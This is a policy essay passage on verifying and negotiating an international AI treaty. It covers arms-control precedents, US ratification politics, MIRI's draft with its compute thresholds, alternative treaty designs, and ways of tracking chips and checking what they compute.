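The inspected state's security limits how much monitoring it can accept, because an inspecting state that learned too much would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than that, no deal can satisfy both sides. Satellites and spies can sometimes avoid this problem, because they may provide enough information without inspections.

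Coe and Vaynman apply this to several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no deal on aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and British officials feared inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had. In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to keep inspectors out even after he had suspended his weapons programmes. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

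The INF talks show how negotiators can agree on inspections while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sensitive factories. In the second round, American officials proposed inspecting a single production facility, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their military had exaggerated the risk from inspections. The two sides then agreed on inspections that were still intrusive by the standards of earlier treaties.

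These cases fit the theory well, but the theory assumes that a state will respond when it detects cheating. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington often avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. Better inspections will deter a rival less if it expects no punishment.

The temptation to cheat on an AI treaty depends heavily on what leaders believe about the technology. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, has no reason to build it in secret, but one who expects to control it may see a chance of permanent military superiority. Campaigners who convince governments of the danger could therefore reduce how much inspection a treaty needs, though each government would also have to believe that the others were convinced.

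The theory suggests that chips would be easier to control than finished models. Large groups of chips need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find many of these sites but cannot show whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors on site could find out, but they might also see military work, steal a company's model or learn how to sabotage the site. Negotiators would need a counterpart to the INF sensor that reports the size of a training run and little else.

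A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy onto portable drives, so inspectors might have to search almost any secure computer to be sure that nobody had kept a banned one. Governments would be very unlikely to allow that. A treaty that stops dangerous training before it begins avoids much of this problem, but not for models that already exist.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

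Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make it hardest to detect cheating without exposing secrets. They assess 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

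| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to identify** | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | Warships: modest prospects, with little or no inspection |
| **Military use hard to identify** | Nuclear technology: modest prospects, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: worst prospects |

The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depends on inspections. States accepted them partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. By contrast, talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly from the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one, and inspecting it could expose military and commercial secrets.

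The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had also become easier to recognise, because both countries now kept them in underground silos while civilian space rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. If so, governments that want to control AI can improve their monitoring, or they can require companies to build and run data centres in ways that make violations easier to see.

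Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because a military system may look the same as a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and because AI will probably spread through most of the economy and the armed forces. They suggest that states should restrict harmful behaviour instead of the technology. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which makes the approach useless to campaigners who fear that the first serious failure would leave no chance to recover.

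Their prediction applies less directly to a pause, because a pause would stop large training runs whether their purpose was military or civilian. Inspectors would only have to distinguish large training runs from permitted computing, which is still difficult, and could ignore what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman describe a comparable option from the 1930s. A ban on all motor vehicles would have made limits on armies much easier to check, but no government would have accepted it. A pause on frontier AI would be less disruptive than such a ban, though the companies and countries that expect to profit from AI would still object.

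The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test controls on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe say most of the technologies they left out would fall into the group with the worst prospects. Advanced AI chips may be an exception, because only a few companies can make them, much as few facilities can enrich uranium. But the chips end up in data centres that serve many customers, so inspecting those centres exposes more than inspecting an enrichment plant does.

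### Which precedents fit AI badly

Under the INF Treaty, two hostile powers accepted intrusive inspections. The treaty covered government-owned missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. It is a limited model for AI because private companies own most advanced AI chips and would keep using them for permitted work under many possible agreements.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because dangerous biological research can look like medical research. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years after joining. A superintelligence treaty with no better verification would mainly restrain governments that intended to comply anyway.

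The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent because its inspectors visit private factories that make ordinary products. Chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets, and AI developers would want the same. However, most major armies no longer thought chemical weapons were very useful by the 1990s, whereas armies increasingly want AI and investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

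Campaigners often cite the NPT, but it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their dominance. The United States and China might like a similar arrangement for AI, in which they regulate themselves and keep other countries behind. Campaigners who want a worldwide ban are asking both countries to give up superintelligence as well.

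Governments may sign a treaty for reasons that campaigners dislike. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of such agreements (disarmament, stability and national advantage) and shows that Nixon pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An American official might support limits on AI because they would preserve an American lead. This argument could win votes in Washington, but it would also give Beijing a reason to refuse.

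### Getting a treaty through the Senate

In the United States, the two-thirds rule gives a determined minority of senators the power to stop a treaty. The table shows six votes.

| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 80 | 19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | 83 | 15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1974 | 90 | 0 |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 93 | 5 |
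| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74 | 26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 |

The INF Treaty was helped by having a conservative president whom few Republicans could accuse of weakness. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, needed a Republican Senate to approve the last two treaties. He won the chemical weapons vote with only seven votes to spare and lost the 1999 vote almost entirely on party lines. This supports Sanders's hope that Trump could do for AI what Reagan did for missiles. Even a Democratic majority in the Senate would need many Republican votes to approve a treaty.

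Knopf finds that campaigners can regain influence during ratification by working with a president who supports the treaty. Opponents can also use ratification to weaken verification. The Senate attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of which stops inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis. A similar condition on an AI treaty could make other countries doubt American compliance.

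To bind companies, Congress would normally also have to pass a law with criminal penalties and access for inspectors. It passed the law for the chemical weapons treaty in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate vote.

### Executive agreements and withdrawal

Executive agreements do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some rest on the president's own powers, while others depend on a law or resolution that both houses of Congress pass by ordinary majorities. Nixon used congressional approval in 1972 for an interim agreement on nuclear missiles. An AI agreement approved this way would need fewer Senate votes than a treaty, although senators could still filibuster and raise the requirement to 60.

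A purely presidential agreement is quicker but has a weaker legal basis. A 1961 law, still in force as amended, bars the president from committing the United States to militarily significant arms limits without a treaty or legislation. It is unclear whether a limit on commercial AI training would count. The president also cannot create crimes alone, so an agreement that restricted private companies would depend on powers Congress had already granted, such as export controls.

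Later presidents can easily reverse commitments made without Senate approval. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even less secure because it was a political commitment rather than a binding agreement, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that an American commitment on AI would last beyond the next election.

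Senate approval adds less protection against withdrawal than it might seem to. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump from the INF Treaty in 2019, both without asking the Senate for permission. The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending one with Taiwan. Still, the broad support a treaty needs makes a sudden reversal less likely, and any law that Congress passes to enforce it remains in effect until it expires or Congress repeals it.

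Most arms treaties let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The notice period is three months for the NPT and was six for the INF Treaty. The landmine ban also requires six months' notice, but a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Three months' notice of withdrawal may be too short for an AI treaty if countries keep their chips. A country that left the INF Treaty after destroying its missiles would have had to build new ones, but a country that left an AI treaty could use its existing chips for banned training as soon as the notice expired. At 40% of their rated speed, a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times PauseAI's threshold, in about a month. Negotiators could require longer notice, or they could require parties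 to remove or disable some chips so that a country that left would need time to catch up.

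## What the proposed AI treaties would prohibit

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to prevent this kind of quick exit. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that year it would have to hand over its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. The draft came out in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed it in May 2026. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models during the halt.

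### Who would be in charge

Article I bars each country from developing superintelligence or letting anyone on its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that broke the limits could not defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless. The American and British bills have no such rule.

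Under Article III, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

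An earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, shared power more widely. It had a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions needed only a majority. The newer version is less fair to other countries but more realistic, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority overrule it on national security.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Under one proposal, Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

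### Limits on training and chips

Article IV sets the main limits. Developers could train models with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, but the technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

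A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a company could keep improving a large model trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft does not try to ban their use.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a tenth of PauseAI's threshold and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost only about $1 million. MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation creating a superintelligence would take. It would prefer to limit abilities, but inspectors can estimate only computation in advance. *The Role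 of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls compute thresholds imperfect but among the best ways to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

Article V covers groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Countries would have 120 days to register all larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities, where the owners could still use them for permitted work. This deadline looks optimistic, because the proposal's timetable gives authorities up to two years to find the smallest clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later tightened the rule so that a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

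Under Article VI, monitors would track new AI chips from the factory to a registered facility, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any. The Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty. Article VII would let monitors check what the chips are doing. If the monitors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

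### How long it takes to reach each limit

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At a realistic 40% of that speed, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so

time in seconds = training limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
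|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 181 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The owner of the largest unregistered cluster could pass the monitoring limit in less than three weeks. Reaching the banned level would take about five years, and AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But a site with 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run between weekly inspections, so monitors would have to watch it continuously.

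Scher and colleagues give shorter times, with 16 chips taking 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume the chips run at 50% of their maximum speed and use less precise numbers, which roughly doubles that speed. The treaty would count these less precise operations in full. Negotiators would be safer using these figures, since a cheat would choose the fastest method available. Two years is still a long time to keep a training run secret, though much less reassuring than five years.

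### How better algorithms weaken the limits

A FLOP limit restricts how much computation developers use, but they keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI cites, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today (3⁵ is 243), which is roughly half the computation used in the largest known training run of 2025. A model trained at the legal limit could then be about as capable as a recent frontier model.

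The rate of improvement is uncertain, and small differences compound quickly. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the time it takes the required computation to halve was five to 14 months. MIRI thinks newer data show a much faster trend than threefold a year, but gives no figure, so the last row below only illustrates a faster rate.

| Improvement per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after five years, in today's terms |
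|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ |

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but lower limits would soon affect ordinary computer owners. At a threefold annual improvement, one H100 could do the work of today's 16 after two and a half years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so a home computer could match today's 16 H100s within about five years. Governments could hardly inspect every home computer, and the writers think it would be wrong to try.

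Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers.

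The writers also worry about sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Negotiators could plan for steady improvement by lowering the limits on a schedule, but they would have no warning of a secret breakthrough.

The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Governments could keep track of that many people. But a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI, and the paper acknowledges that this would be hard to detect.

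Even a mostly successful research ban would not keep the limits effective forever. Suppose it slowed algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold a year. After five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, and after 20 years to 1.9 × 10²⁶. Since the halt might last for decades, the technical body would probably still have to lower the limits.

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, but that provision is already out of date in one respect. MIRI thought that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to help create a superintelligence. It warned that once models could automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained them. By November 2026, Anthropic was using its models in research on their successors, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive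 rules than MIRI's draft contains.

### Enforcement, revision and exit

Article X lets a country request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but the Council must approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority vote. Both countries would still monitor each other through their intelligence agencies.

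If one country accused another of violating the treaty, Article XI would give the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then require closer monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII would also let countries sabotage a project that appears to be building superintelligence or, as a last resort, use military force against it.

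Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to check whether the training limits are still low enough. Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years, but only the Council could vote on amendments, though other countries could suggest them. Many governments would find this arrangement hard to accept, because under the usual rules of international law an amendment binds only the countries that agree to it.

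Article XV requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up chips. These rules would work best against small countries. If the United States or China decided to leave, it would probably keep its chips, and other countries could do little about it without risking war. The writers mention stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out, such as installing switches that would let each power shut down the other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries. But both powers might refuse to let a rival switch off computers that much of their economies depended on.

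### Other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit, but would also ban people from possessing or using models above it. This ban would have affected few systems in 2023, but now it would outlaw many that people use every day. Models above 10²¹ FLOP would have needed safeguards such as outside audits. The draft left the creation of an international agency to later negotiations, and said the cap could end once that agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

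The conditional AI safety treaty would let national AI safety institutes pause projects they judged too risky, but would not ban large training runs in advance. Auditors would examine each model above a compute threshold, as well as the developer's security and management. Companies would find this treaty much easier to accept than MIRI's halt.

But the institutes might rarely have strong enough evidence to pause anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which proposes the treaty, acknowledges that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. It cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may not be dangerous either. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Most projects would continue if the institutes had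 to prove danger before stopping them, but if developers had to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil want, the treaty could stop almost as much as a ban would.

"Red lines" prohibit particular abilities or behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Red lines do not become weaker as algorithms improve, because they do not depend on computation. But a developer may not discover that a model has crossed one until after training it. Regulators could combine red lines with a compute threshold by testing models above the threshold and stopping any that cross a red line.

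Other proposals would give a joint international laboratory the sole right to build the most powerful models. The campaigner Tolga Bilge suggested reserving training runs above 10²³ FLOP for such a laboratory and banning all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil suggested a similar consortium for models above 10²⁴. A shared project would reduce the pressure to race while letting scientists study advanced AI. However, members would have to agree on who controlled the results, and MIRI objects that an international laboratory would not know how to make superintelligence safe either.

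In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on the threat of sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that tried to gain control of the world through AI could expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and eventually by bombing data centres. No legislature would have to ratify this arrangement, but without agreed limits or inspectors, a government might mistake ordinary training for a dangerous project and attack it, or notice a dangerous one too late.

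| Design | What triggers it | What it forbids | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training computation, size of chip clusters, type of research | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | The US and China agree that development is safe |
| 2023 compute cap | Training computation | Developing, possessing or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP | An agency shows it can build advanced AI safely |
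| Conditional treaty | Training computation, then audits | Projects with unacceptable risks | Each pause ends when the risks become acceptable |
| Red lines | A specified ability or behaviour | Building or using systems that cross the line | Usually permanent |
| Joint laboratory | Training computation or estimated risk | Advanced development anywhere else | Members decide what to build or release |
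| Threat of sabotage | A rival's attempt to gain dominance | Nothing in law | When countries stop making the threat |

### Objections to MIRI's draft

Some AI safety researchers doubt that a long halt could last or would be the best use of the time. They would rather let developers build gradually more capable systems under strict control and use those systems to help make later ones safe. They think MIRI's draft lacks a proper exit plan, since governments might abandon a halt after ten years without having learned enough to proceed safely.

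The writers list possible conditions for ending the halt, including a safety research field with years of proven success, broad expert agreement on its methods and protection against misuse. They want a closely monitored international project to do the eventual development. They concede that AI might speed up safety research but think counting on this would be reckless, because systems capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust.

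This answer explains the goal of the halt reasonably well but is weak on how to end it. None of the conditions appears in the treaty's articles. Either the United States or China could veto any relaxation of the limits, so one government could prolong the halt after most experts thought it safe to resume development. Requiring regular votes on published safety criteria could improve the treaty, though somebody would still have to judge whether developers had met the criteria.

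The research restrictions could also do harm. The draft allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery, but a ban on better AI chips would deprive those researchers of faster computers. It might also stop some safety research. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique but also helped turn language models into useful products, so an official could reasonably classify such work as safety research or as prohibited work.

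In the United States, restrictions on teaching and publishing would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb design, because researchers have already published so much of it.

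Critics also fear that the treaty would concentrate power. A French university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, although France would have no vote on the rules. Governments could also misuse the monitoring of researchers to control people they disliked. The treaty's proponents reply that if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might hold unmatched power. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will persuade few governments that do not, since they would be giving real power to Washington and Beijing to prevent something they consider unlikely.

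The provision on force is probably the most dangerous part of the draft. Each country would decide for itself whether it had credible evidence against another, and the Council would review an attack only afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack. Under the treaty, parties are not supposed to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear-armed country whose data centre had just been destroyed might do so anyway.

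The legal basis for such attacks is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Governments have long disputed whether a country may strike first to stop an attack that is about to happen. A training run that might produce a dangerous system is a much weaker justification for striking first, and countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to its rules.

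The proposal argues that frightened governments would use force with or without a treaty, as the United States and Israel did against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and that clear rules would deter cheating and give governments other options to try first. The draft requires attackers to explain their actions publicly and stop once the threat has ended. These limits are useful, but the treaty would be safer if it required independent confirmation of a violation before countries used force, except in an emergency.

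Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement, writing that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. MIRI replies that governments often reject a policy until a crisis, public pressure or better understanding suddenly changes their minds, and suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The two countries could first start tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They could then notify each other of large training runs, test ways of monitoring them, and only later negotiate binding limits.

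These steps are more realistic than an immediate halt, but a slow process would make the draft's thresholds obsolete. MIRI chose them for an agreement that would take effect within one or two years. If negotiations took five years and algorithms improved threefold annually, keeping models to the same level of ability would require lowering the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount at which the current draft would begin monitoring.

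## How compliance with an AI treaty could be verified

Neither the United States nor China would accept a limit on AI training without evidence that the other was complying. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. The second check is harder because inspectors may not know where to look.

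Most proposals focus on chips, which are easier to control than data or software. The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023), which proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records showing how they trained the model, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

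### From the factory to the buyer

A few companies dominate the production of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Fewer than 20 factories produce cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

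Inspectors in these factories could count the chips, record their serial numbers and compare one supplier's figures with another's. Each H100 uses five working stacks of memory, so a factory operator who hid 100,000 chips would have to explain where half a million stacks had gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts of nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives chip registries a high rating for use in a treaty partly because they resemble this system.

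Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of AI chips in 2024. A government could cheat a tracking system by reporting working chips as defective, since every chip factory produces some scrap. MIRI's draft treaty therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody could hide an AI chip factory today because of its size and complexity. But China has an emerging AI chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. MIRI's draft treaty would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track.

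### Chips already sold or smuggled

For older chips, monitors would begin with the sales records of chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners from public information. Governments could probably trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner, enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

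Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace, because the buyer named in the records no longer has them. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 would be a serious problem for a treaty, since together they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, PauseAI's threshold, in about three days.

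Police can look for smuggled chips by posing as buyers and by watching the repair trade, where broken chips come back into use. This works against private smugglers, but a government that wants the chips for itself will not investigate its own suppliers. Governments could also offer to buy unregistered chips. Buying a million H100s at 2025 prices would have cost about $31 billion. A company with a few dozen undeclared chips might accept, but a secret military project would refuse.

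If monitors tracked all new chip production, a hidden stock of chips could only shrink as the chips wore out, though better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful to a violator.

### Registration and location

Under MIRI's draft, countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth.

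The simplest way to confirm a register is to send inspectors to each declared site, where they would check a random sample of the chips and install cameras and seals to show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible now. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the agency's methods might carry over to AI.

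A country could try to move chips between inspections or leave broken ones in their place. Continuous filming and checks on everything that leaves the building would make this difficult. The larger obstacle to inspections is that they could expose military secrets.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored on it. If a government extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place while the real chip was used elsewhere.

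Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. In November 2024 they thought secure location checks were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and expected the checks to take another two to five years. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but it is optional, so smugglers can choose not to install it.

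Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor next to the AI chip. In one version, both sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Technicians could add this version to existing chips, and the processor could check what the chip computes as well as where it is. Each government would still have to trust that the other had not built in a secret weakness. FlexHEGs would also not help with smuggled chips unless someone found them.

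### Finding a hidden site

Suppose a government keeps 10,000 H100s off the register. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the time they need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP is

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 10,000 chips alone would draw 7 megawatts (MW), at 700 watts each. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the whole site would draw about 10 MW. Nvidia's eight-chip server has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, which gives nearly 13 MW for 10,000 chips, or about 14 MW with cooling.

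An electricity company would notice a steady load of that size but could not tell what caused it, because data centres, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and any of these could hide 10,000 AI chips without using unusual amounts of power. A government could also generate the electricity on site. Power monitoring alone could therefore easily miss the site.

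Satellites have a better chance of detecting data centres. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. This was one small study, and nobody had tried to conceal the sites. A government could hide its chips underground or inside a factory that already had large cooling towers. Vibration sensors might detect underground machinery, but only if they were nearby.

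| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | 3 days | Large buildings, substations and power lines |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | 29 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | 289 days | Little: hospitals and hotels use similar coolers |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | 8 years | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container |

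Researchers disagree about how small a site intelligence agencies could find. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that searches might work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, while Scher and colleagues thought a year later that agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten accept the lower figure for sites that nobody conceals, but say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

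Assessments based only on public research may be too pessimistic about governments' abilities. Still, a treaty should rely mainly on tracking AI chips in a register and use satellites to look for mistakes or lies in it.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Inspectors can be sure that an unpowered chip is not training a banned model. If the owner is to keep using the chip, inspectors need evidence of what it is doing, ideally without seeing the owner's models or customers' data.

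Evidence of compliance could come from the chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties agree on a program and see its result without seeing each other's data. Using this feature would avoid the need for much new hardware, but it may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. New security features would take years to reach most of the world's chips. The chips would also be hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

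Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. A network tap records the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure how much power the chips use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that engineers could use older manufacturing methods to build simple devices that all sides could inspect, or even make together.

1. Taps in the owner's data centre produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if the owner altered it.
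2. Inspectors choose which pieces of work to examine.
3. The owner sends the relevant data and programs to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

No neutral data centre of this kind exists. The taps are also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic, and does not cover undeclared chips.

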